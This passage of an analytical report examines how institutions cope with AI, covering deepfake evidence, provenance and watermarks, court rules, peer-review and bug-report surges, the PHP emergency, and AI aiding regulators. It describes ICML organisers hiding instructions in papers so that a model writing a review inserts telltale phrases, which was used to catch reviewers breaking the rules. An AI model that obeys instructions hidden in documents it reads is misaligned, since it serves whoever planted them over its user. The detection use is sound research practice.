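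Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered an official survey in early 2026 had seen a party challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* (2026). The survey misses fakes that nobody challenged. In one Texas case, prosecutors indicted an innocent person on fabricated recordings from an informant, and the fabrication became public only when the informant was sentenced. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established whether AI produced those recordings.

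### Deepfakes in elections

The evidence suggests that deepfakes mostly did not disrupt the 2024 elections, though many people had expected them to. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them, such as when campaigns translated speeches. Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI, by putting a false caption on an old photograph or hiring an impersonator.

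Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral AI-made items across the British, French and European elections that summer, and no sign that they changed a result. One explanation is that people who want to believe false political stories already have plenty, and most other voters pay such stories little attention, so adding more makes little difference.

This is a good argument about national persuasion, where voters hear from many sources, but a weaker one about a message that reaches a few people just before a deadline. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. Biden won easily, but a similar call to poll workers, in the voice of a local official, could close a polling station for hours. AI tools have also improved a lot since 2024, so these findings are a weak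 guide to the next close local race.

### Signed provenance records

Provenance is a checkable record of where a document, image or recording came from and how it was changed. The main standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. It works as follows:

1. A camera or AI generator calculates a short code from the file. Almost any change to the file would produce a different code.
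2. The device writes a manifest, a list of statements about when and how it made the file, and signs the manifest and code with a secret key.
3. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed entry.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the code and checks that the signatures come from trusted makers.

A valid record is evidence that whoever controlled the key signed those statements about that file. It does not prove that the scene was real, because a camera can sign a photograph of a screen showing a deepfake. A missing record proves nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that screenshots and most uploads remove the record, and that using one is optional.

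*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard, reports more basic faults. A photographer showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI image, and Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still showed the signature as valid, while another showed it as invalid. The team also changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google Pixel phone, and the checking tool did not detect the change because the signature did not cover that part of the file.

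The Arizona Secretary of State's office tried the standard on official election images. One image passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so a signature that expires sooner is of little use. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They consider the faults fixable. Version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

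The public won't gain much from the standard until camera makers, software companies and platforms all adopt it. A newsroom can benefit sooner by giving its photographers cameras that digitally sign their photos and by checking files before anyone uploads them.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI generator puts into its content, so it can survive a screenshot that destroys a signed record. In one method for text, the generator uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two equal groups and slightly favours one. A 200-word passage without the watermark would contain about 100 words from the favoured groups. The chance of it containing 140 or more is less than one in 100 million.

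A detected watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's generator produced or edited the item. But rewriting text weakens its watermark, and *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) warns that AI editing can remove an invisible watermark from an image. People who run an open model can often switch its watermark off. Someone can also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to make it look fake, which would help anyone who wants to dismiss real evidence as AI-made (the "liar's dividend").

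AI companies have to add watermarks and give others a way to read them. OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, told a federal rules committee in October 2026 that each company runs its own system, so there is no universal way to check. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests using a watermark to point to the signed record, so that a platform can recover the record after someone removes it.

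### Detection after the fact

A detector looks for signs of AI in an item, even one without a signature or watermark. Its big advantage is that a bank or newsroom can use it without anyone else's cooperation. But the result is only an estimate of how closely the item resembles fakes the developers knew about. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested freely available detectors on fakes shared online in 2024. The detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older laboratory tests.

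Even a much better detector can flag more genuine videos than fake ones when fakes are rare. If a bank screened 10,000 identity videos, 1% of them fake, with a detector that is right 95% of the time for both fake and genuine videos, it would flag about 95 fakes and 495 genuine videos.

| Videos | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 fake | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 genuine | 495 | 9,405 |

The detector raises 590 alarms, and 495 of them, about five in six, wrongly flag genuine customers. For 19 of every 20 alarms to be correct, the detector must wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,000 genuine videos.

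The same detector is more useful where fakes are more common. If half of the recordings that reach a forensic laboratory are fake, 95% of its alarms will be correct. An institution should therefore respond to an alarm by checking further, for example by calling the customer back, and not reject anyone on the alarm alone.

### Whether platforms keep and show the labels

In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* tested how well provenance records and watermarks work in practice. A reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content.

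| Platform | Share labelled |
|---|---:|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram (images) | 14% |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since an audit the previous October. These were easy cases, because the reporter used well-known generators and did not try to hide anything. Some failures came from companies using different labels. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) found that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, because those three did not read the field where Meta had recorded the images' origin.

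The public has few ways to check whether content is AI-made. In August, Indicator looked for detection tools from 13 AI companies. It found them for six companies and fooled all but one of the tools.

### The EU's marking duty

Companies that sell generative AI in the EU must now add machine-readable marks to its output. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Anyone who publishes deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must generally label them visibly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

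Companies can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the law, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* (2026) warns that national authorities may still interpret the law differently. The duty has already changed some products. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* (2026) says the company began automatically attaching C2PA records to AI-made content in August, citing new regulations.

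The law should make honest companies' AI output easier to recognise, but it will do little about a fraudster who runs an open model at home. It also places the duty to mark output on the companies that make AI systems, while Indicator's audit suggests that many labels disappear when content is posted on platforms. A California law signed in 2025 addresses that gap more directly by requiring large platforms to show provenance data from January 2027.

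### New rules for American courts

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the evidence rules in US federal courts, has two drafts on AI. One of them, Rule 707, covers output that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a facial recognition match. A party that offered such output without an expert witness would have to show that it met the reliability standard for expert testimony.

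Draft Rule 901(c) covers suspected deepfakes. At present, a party only has to offer enough evidence for a jury to find a recording genuine, and testimony from a witness who recognises it usually suffices. Under the draft, a challenger would first have to produce evidence that AI fabricated the recording. The party offering it would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. A witness's testimony would not normally meet that standard, because a good fake can fool an honest witness.

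The draft guards against both errors and is close to what most judges say they would do without it. But it could favour whoever has better records. The committee's adviser has listed eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge, and Brinsa points out that at least six concern the file's history or outside evidence rather than anything a person could see or hear in it. A company with a secure archive could answer such a challenge more easily than someone who, like the victim in Iowa, received a video with no traceable history.

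The committee decided in May that deepfakes were too rare in court to justify a new rule yet. It wants to keep a finished text in reserve, the same strategy Wilkinson and colleagues recommend for international crises. But the text would not take effect quickly. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years away at the earliest, and the deepfake rule has not yet gone out for public comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November, officials were moving towards shelving the project.

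Waiting to write new rules is reasonable when a party openly challenges evidence as fake, because judges can handle those challenges under existing rules. Waiting would be easier to defend if courts had some way to find the fakes that nobody challenges. Ontario is moving sooner. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that the province has draft rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

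### Proving that someone is a person

An institution could ask people to prove that they are human instead of looking for signs of AI. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" for this. A government or company would check that an applicant was a real person who did not already have its credential, then store a secret key on the person's phone. The phone could prove to a website that its owner held a credential without revealing whose it was. Each website would see a different pseudonym, so websites could not combine their records to track someone.

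A credential shows that a person is behind an account, but not that the person wrote the answers. People could rent their credentials to someone running AI agents. Requiring credentials would still make fraud more expensive. A fake survey response that now costs five cents might cost several dollars if it needed a rented credential, and a blocked credential would be hard to replace.

Cryptography can protect credential holders' privacy from websites, but the issuer still has to make sure nobody enrols twice. The company World does this by scanning people's irises. In 2024, regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting the scans, partly because of how much data it collected. World says it deletes the images, but people have to trust it, and nobody can replace an iris after a leak. Checking government documents avoids the scan but excludes people without papers, and it could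 let a hostile government learn who holds a credential.

If most websites required a credential, anyone the issuers refused would lose much of their access to public life. Having several competing issuers would reduce that danger, but each extra issuer would also let a person get another credential. The case for these schemes is strongest where each person must be counted only once, as in surveys and public consultations, and weak for ordinary reading and posting.

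### What would show that authentication is keeping up

Banks could hire testers to try to open accounts and order payments using the latest AI voice and video tools, while genuine customers went through the same checks. The banks would then publish the share of fakes that got through and the share of genuine customers they turned away. If both rates stayed low for several years while AI tools improved, authentication would be keeping up. A bank that stopped more fakes only by rejecting more genuine customers would be shifting the burden onto those customers.

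Indicator's audit of platforms is worth repeating now that the EU duty covers older systems. The repeat should include both genuine photographs that have signed records and items that someone has cropped, compressed or edited with AI. Survey researchers could put the same questions to an online panel and to people they interview in person. They could also hide a known number of AI respondents in the panel to see how many their checks find.

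Courts have the least evidence about fakes, because they learn of them mainly from the parties. Forensic examiners could trace the history of a random sample of recordings from closed cases, including recordings that nobody questioned. If they found almost no fabrications among several thousand recordings, the committee would have good reason to keep its rule in reserve. Even a few would mean that some people had probably lost cases or gone to prison because of fake recordings.

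## Whether institutions can check what they receive when AI multiplies it

Courts, journals and software makers might fall behind in checking what they receive even if they could spot every forgery. AI helps people produce many more genuine papers, legal filings and reports of software flaws. Someone has to check each one, and a correct proof can take as long to review as a wrong one.

### How a queue gets out of control

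If an office can review 100 items a week, it can keep up with 90, but when it receives 120, its backlog grows by 20 every week. After a year, 1,040 items are waiting, and a new one has to wait more than ten weeks for review. This happens even if every item is correct and the reviewers work as hard as ever.

Trouble starts before arrivals reach 100, because items arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. If arrivals and review times both vary randomly, a standard formula gives the average number of items in the office:

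ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the number of arrivals divided by the number the office can review. The queue averages 9 items with 90 arrivals a week and 99 items with 99 arrivals, so a 10% rise in arrivals makes it eleven times as long.

An institution with a fixed deadline, such as a scientific conference, cannot let a queue build up. If it spreads the time for 100 reviews over 120 items, each item gets 17% less attention and the error rate rises. Outsiders would find this much harder to notice than a backlog.

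The usual remedies act on different parts of the queue.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra staff | More items reviewed each week | Skilled reviewers are scarce and take years to train |
| Fees | Fewer items arrive | A fee that barely troubles a company may stop a student |
| Limits per person | Fewer items arrive from prolific senders | They do nothing about many people who each send one item |
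| Automated sorting | Fewer items reach a human reviewer | The software rejects some good items that nobody reads |

If the office hires enough people to review 120 items a week, the backlog stops growing but stays at 1,040 items. At 130 a week, the office would clear it in two years.

Automated sorting works faster. Suppose 40 of the 120 weekly items are poor, and software rejects 30 of those along with 4 of the 80 good ones. The reviewers are left with 86 items a week and can keep up again, but the office rejects about 200 good items a year that no reviewer has read.

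### Papers and their reviewers

Researchers post papers on arXiv, the largest server for work that has not yet been peer reviewed. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. Monthly submissions took eight years to double from about 10,000 to 20,000, and then only two to double again.

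On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. It still received a record 42,152 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns submitting. One month is too short to judge the limit, and submissions might have risen even faster without it.

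The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, made more ambitious changes for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the committee's reason: AI makes it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them, and such authors could not explain their results at a conference. The committee calls its five rules experiments:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
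- Authors' names appear on their papers.
- The organisers post every submission publicly, which discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may all use AI, but they must disclose how.

The video requirement is the most original of these measures. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* specify a talk of 20 to 30 minutes with at least one author visible. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This makes it much harder to submit a paper one doesn't understand, and adds perhaps a day of work for an author who does understand it.

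STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. In early November the public list held 1,665 papers. If each needs three reviews, the 99 committee members and their helpers have to produce about 50 reviews per member, up from 24. The final number of papers may be lower, because STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors missed the 16 November video deadline.

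The rise doesn't prove that the rules failed, because two other theory conferences with earlier deadlines grew by 50% and 66%, and AI's mathematical ability improved a great deal that autumn. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which covers machine learning, tripled from 20,000 to 60,000. The better test of STOC's rules will be whether reviewers find the papers easier to judge. The organisers of STOC's sister conference, FOCS, are surveying researchers until January about changing FOCS's review process.

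ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for conferences on language technology, instead ties the number of papers to the number of reviewers. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) requires each submission to name a qualified person who will review other papers, and one person may support at most two submissions. Papers that don't name a reviewer enter a lottery for the remaining capacity. Because the number of reviewers grows with submissions, the workload should stay under control even if submissions double again, provided the new reviewers do the job properly.

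### Reviews that AI helped to write

Reviewers facing more papers have a reason to let AI write their reviews. *Are we still able to recognize pearls* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that the share of reviews generated by AI rose from almost none before 2022 to about 20% at the ICLR conference and 12% at the journal *Nature Communications* in 2025.

These estimates depend heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. One classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and the other 5%, mainly because they differed in how they classified reviews that a person wrote and AI polished. AI use has clearly grown, but nobody knows how many reviewers let AI judge papers for them.

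The best evidence on how this affects decisions comes from a randomized experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied two policies. One banned language models entirely, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the work. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random 10% to the ban.

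The ban made almost no difference to the outcome. Reviewers accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the looser policy, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer.

Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported a use it prohibited. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers covered by the ban that made a model insert two unusual phrases into its review. This caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and the organisers rejected 497 of their papers. But this method flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, so it missed most of the AI use the survey suggests.

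The experiment is fairly strong evidence that a conference can allow limited help from AI without changing which papers it accepts. It is weaker evidence about reviews that AI writes in full, because neither policy permitted them and both groups contained some rule-breakers. It also does not show that either group chose the right papers.

Conference organisers can also try to improve papers before they are submitted. ICLR gave authors access to a Google tool that looks for errors. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that when ICML offered the tool earlier, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Fewer errors should make each review quicker, but the tool does not reduce the number of papers.

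### Invented citations in court

A lawyer can produce a brief with AI in minutes, but the judge and the other side still have to check it. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a database of more than 2,000 rulings worldwide about material that AI invented. Most involve people representing themselves.

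The French researcher Damien Charlotin's database tracks legal decisions, so it misses any invented case that nobody noticed. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a British list of confirmed and suspected cases, which grew from 76 on 3 September 2026 to 100 on 28 October, about three a week. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism looked only at England and Wales in 2026 and found at least 25 cases with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

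Some of these counts may include ordinary human mistakes. On 4 December the Nebraska Supreme Court found two nonexistent cases in a brief whose author denied using generative AI to write the section containing them. The court did not decide how they got there, but a tracker of AI incidents listed the case, as Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports. Even 2,000 decisions are few compared with the hundreds of thousands of civil cases that US federal courts alone receive each year. The counts also leave out the wider growth in genuine filings, which AI makes easier to write.

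Judges have responded mostly by punishing individuals. The Nebraska court struck out the false citations and the arguments that relied on them, then referred the lawyer for discipline. Another court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 personally for citing real cases with quotations that did not exist. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that this lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. When told of the error, he removed the quotation marks but did not correct his inaccurate account of the cases.

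Sanctions reduce the number of faulty filings by punishing carelessness, which works best on lawyers who could lose their licence. They deter people representing themselves less, since these people often don't know that AI invents cases. Courts would do better to check these people's citations automatically when they file and give them a chance to correct any errors. Free tools can already compare citations with real court records. But software that only confirms that a case exists would have missed the false quotations, which someone had to check against the decisions themselves.

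### Software flaws

Software makers receive reports of flaws from outside researchers, and everyone else learns from public databases which flaws matter. The most widely used is the US National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts add a severity score and a list of affected products to each published flaw. Banks and hospitals use this information to decide what to fix first.

The database began falling behind in February 2024. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but about 48,000 new ones arrived. In April 2026 the agency that runs it stopped trying to analyse everything. The agency now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to use and flaws in software that is critical or used by the federal government. Most of the growth came before AI was good at finding flaws, so the database was already overloaded when AI added to the work.

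This is a sensible way to use scarce analysts, but a small company with unusual software may now find the software's flaws listed without a score. It then has to assess them itself or pay someone who can, so some of the backlog has moved to organisations with less expertise.

At the end of January 2026, the volunteers behind curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices, stopped paying researchers who report flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had found that the share of reports describing a real flaw fell from more than 15% to less than 5% as people sent in plausible but false reports generated by AI. If checking a report takes three people an hour each, finding one real flaw went from taking less than 20 hours of work to more than 60. In March the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewarded people who found flaws in open-source software, paused new submissions.

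By April, Stenberg said that most of the junk reports had stopped and the share describing real flaws had recovered, but that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Linux kernel maintainers also faced a surge. They said that most of the new reports were correct and that they had to bring in more people to handle them. Curl's decision to stop paying for reports may have discouraged junk, though AI models also improved over those months. Even with less junk, developers can clear the growing backlog of correct reports only by fixing the flaws.

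### The PHP emergency

The contents of a correct report have to stay secret while it waits to be dealt with, so a longer wait means keeping the secret for longer. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, had to fix two critical flaws that let an attacker run programs on a website's server without logging in. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models. The developers planned to release the fixes on 21 October, but information leaked before then.

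Several security companies saw attempted attacks before the fixes were released, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). OffSeq, a security firm that runs decoy servers to attract attackers, reports a suspicious request about 16 hours before the release (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's report of an attempt on 17 October, four days before the release. A website that installed the fixes immediately might therefore already have been exposed for days.

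Site owners could do little in the meantime. One PHP developer said the only real protection was to install the fix, so some organisations took their sites offline. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

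Confidential disclosure partly passed this test. The flaws did not stay secret until the release, but the developers had enough of a head start to have fixes ready within days of the first known attempt. If the researchers had published the flaws immediately, website owners would have had no fixes to install.

The lack of reported mass attacks is weaker evidence. Taking sites offline may have helped, or the flaws may have been hard to exploit reliably. Attackers may also have quietly broken into some servers and left themselves a way back in. OffSeq saw only nine source addresses in the first 48 hours, but its decoys could record only attempts, not successes.

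The next emergency could be harder to handle. The flaws affected PHP versions going back more than a decade, and sites on the oldest ones had no official fix to install. On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further flaw that would not get an emergency fix. AI also weakens secrecy even without a leak, because two people who run similar models on the same public code may find the same flaw. Software makers may therefore have to fix flaws sooner after a private report, which is difficult when reports are already piling up.

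### What limits cost outsiders and newcomers

Each way of shortening a queue burdens different people. A limit of two papers a month mainly affects prolific researchers, including those who use AI well, since most newcomers rarely have more than one to submit. The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the time its volunteer moderators can spare, and notes that rejected submissions count towards the limit. The limit is a real burden if AI has made some researchers several times as productive, though they can still publish elsewhere.

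A rule that authors must supply a reviewer with every paper is easy for an established laboratory to meet and hard for a student working alone. At ACL Rolling Review, 38% of about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 came from authors with no available publication record. The organisers refused to let newcomers submit one paper without supplying a reviewer, because most authors who supplied no reviewer had submitted only one paper. Newcomers can ask a qualified outsider to vouch for them, which favours those with connections, or they can enter the lottery. If the lottery selected a quarter of its entries, a newcomer would need four attempts on average to be selected, however good the paper was.

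STOC's video is fairer in this respect, because an unknown author can explain a good proof without knowing anyone. But the video disadvantages nervous speakers, and publishing authors' names may favour famous authors. In an experiment at another computer science conference, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) found that reviewers who could see names were more likely to recommend papers by well-known authors. STOC lets authors request exceptions to its rules, which could help if the committee grants them readily.

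Restrictions are hardest to justify in court, where a person may have no alternative. Many people who represent themselves use AI because they cannot get a lawyer, and some now make legitimate claims they could not have written before. Limiting filings would reduce the judge's workload partly by excluding those people. In software, ending payments mostly hurts independent researchers, while employees of large security companies can continue their work.

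### Measuring whether the rules work

The size of an institution's backlog is a poor measure by itself, because the institution can shrink it by reviewing carelessly or turning people away. It should publish the backlog together with the time to a decision, the error rate, and the share of newcomers whose work gets a full review.

Conferences can estimate part of their error rate by giving some papers to two separate groups of reviewers. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS did this with 882 papers in 2021, the groups disagreed on 23% of them. If STOC did this each year and disagreement rose with submissions, its reviewers would probably be rushing. Disagreement would not reveal errors that both groups made, so STOC could also count accepted proofs that later turn out to be wrong.

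Courts could check the citations in a random sample of filings, including those nobody had questioned. They could then estimate how often filings cite invented cases, rather than counting scandals, and compare that rate before and after introducing automatic checks. They should also record how long people without lawyers wait for a decision and how often the checks flag a real case as invented.

For software, the most useful figures are the time from a report to a fix and the share of flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Developers could receive twice as many reports and still be doing well if both figures fell. If the backlog of confirmed but unfixed flaws kept growing, AI would be finding flaws faster than people could repair them, even if developers answered every report the same day.

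## Whether AI can help institutions keep pace

AI can help reviewers get through the extra work it creates. A model that finds a software flaw can often draft the repair, and officials can use AI to read contracts, look for suspicious trades or compare draft laws. If AI sped up officials' work as much as it speeds up the problems they face, governance lag would stop growing, and there would be less reason to slow AI development to give institutions time to adapt. Researchers would still need time to learn how to control more capable models, which is the other main reason to slow development.

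Suppose a banking supervisor wants to know which banks depend on the same AI supplier, and the answer lies in 20,000 contracts. Ten examiners who each read one contract an hour would need about a year. An AI model might read them all in a day, but this helps the supervisor only under four conditions:

- Access: the supervisor has a capable model that it may lawfully use on confidential contracts.
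- Skill: its staff know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer.
- Checking: they can test the results, for instance by rereading 200 contracts chosen at random. If the model misread 5% of the contracts, they would find about ten errors.
- Authority: the supervisor can make banks act on what it learns.

Skilled staff are still necessary because even the best models are unreliable at ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

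### Storm forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center meets all four conditions. In June 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was working with the center, whose forecasters could now see the company's AI predictions alongside those of older models. In that year's Atlantic season, the AI model was among the most accurate at predicting storms' paths.

One season is a small sample, but forecasters can test the models again with every storm. Five days after a forecast, they know where the storm went and how far off each model was. The center also had expert forecasters and was already responsible for issuing forecasts, so it could adopt the model without a new law.

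Financial crises are too rare for this kind of test. Suppose one AI model estimates a 5% chance of a banking crisis each year and another estimates 10%. If exactly one crisis occurs in the next 20 years, that outcome is only about 1.4 times as likely under the first model as under the second, so a central bank would still have little idea which model to trust.

### Security proofs for 123 software libraries

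Mathematical proofs are even easier to check than forecasts, because nobody has to wait for events. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for flaws by "fuzzing", or feeding a program vast numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it crash.

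Fuzzing can find a flaw but cannot show that none remain. An input of 100 bytes can take about 10²⁴¹ values, far more than any computer could try. A proof can cover all of them by showing that every possible path through the program ends safely. Such proofs used to require too much labor for nearly all software. Verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines. People couldn't read that much, but they don't need to. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker, a small program that people have verified, rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again, so it doesn't matter how often the model produces nonsense along the way. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases it had to fix the code before it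 could prove anything about it.

The guarantees apply only to 239 entry points in the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A bank that runs the same library on different hardware gets less assurance. A proof also covers only the stated property. A payment program proven never to crash could still send money to the wrong account, so people have to check that the stated property is the one they need.

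An AI company and its partner carried out this project, so it is evidence of what public institutions could do with AI, not of what they have done. It is still one of the more hopeful answers to the growing backlog of software flaws, because a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws before anyone has to report them. Organisations then have to install the verified code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that more advanced AI will make proofs cheaper but warns that organisational inertia may still prevent adoption.

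### Judging research on AI safety

Much official work can't be checked as readily as a storm forecast or a mathematical proof. An AI security institute with money for five projects, for example, has to choose among 50 proposals without knowing how any would turn out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI can help with such choices. They think AI safety research may have to be automated if automated AI development creates risks faster than human researchers can deal with them.

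They built the test as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research, three for each of 45 questions.
2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each one.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

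An AI model then picked the proposal it thought the researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. This estimate is rough because Baig and colleagues often combined scores from different people when no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

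With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, and only Fable 5's score was statistically distinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues found that just swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to.

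Skill at other work does not seem to make a model good at predicting experts' judgments. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 correctly judged 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

A more basic limit is that the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. They could then talk through their disagreements, while each model judged alone. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong doubted that the setup gave enough resources for a considered opinion.

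Some research choices are easier to check than others. If an institute let AI help choose among quick experiments, it would soon learn from the results if a choice was bad. It would have much less reason to let AI decide which long-term dangers to study, because it might take years to learn whether the choice was right.

### Financial firms and their supervisors

Supervisors use AI less than the firms they oversee. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 352 financial firms and 130 central banks and other authorities between October 2025 and January 2026. "Advanced use" in the table means an organisation has gone beyond pilots and is expanding its use of AI or changing how it works because of it. The other rows include pilots.

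| Use of AI | Fintech companies | Traditional institutions | Authorities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advanced use | 47% | 30% | 20% |
| Older machine learning | 76% | 73% | 53% |
| Generative AI | 69% | 75% | 52% |
| AI agents | 57% | 45% | 28% |

Among all firms, 40% reported advanced use of AI and 52% reported using AI agents. More than half of the firms using agents were still running pilots, so firms' lead over authorities is smaller than it appears. Fintech companies also account for much of that lead. A third of authorities in rich countries reported advanced use, about the same share as traditional institutions worldwide. In poorer countries, only 10% of authorities did.

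Nearly half of the authorities said that a lack of training (48%) or talent (47%) held them back, and almost as many mentioned data (46%) and technology (45%). These are shortages of access and skill, the first two conditions. Authorities that use AI apply it mainly to supervision. 31% were testing or using it to detect market misconduct, and 27% to supervise firms' controls on money laundering.

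Organisations rated themselves, and because participation was voluntary, firms keen on AI probably answered more often. A supervisor also doesn't need to match a bank's use of AI, since it has no customers to serve with a chatbot. The gap in AI agents is more worrying. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that an increasingly autonomous industry could outpace the tools its supervisors use. Officials who have never run an agent may also find it hard to judge a bank's claim that its agents are under control.

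### Central banks' own use of AI

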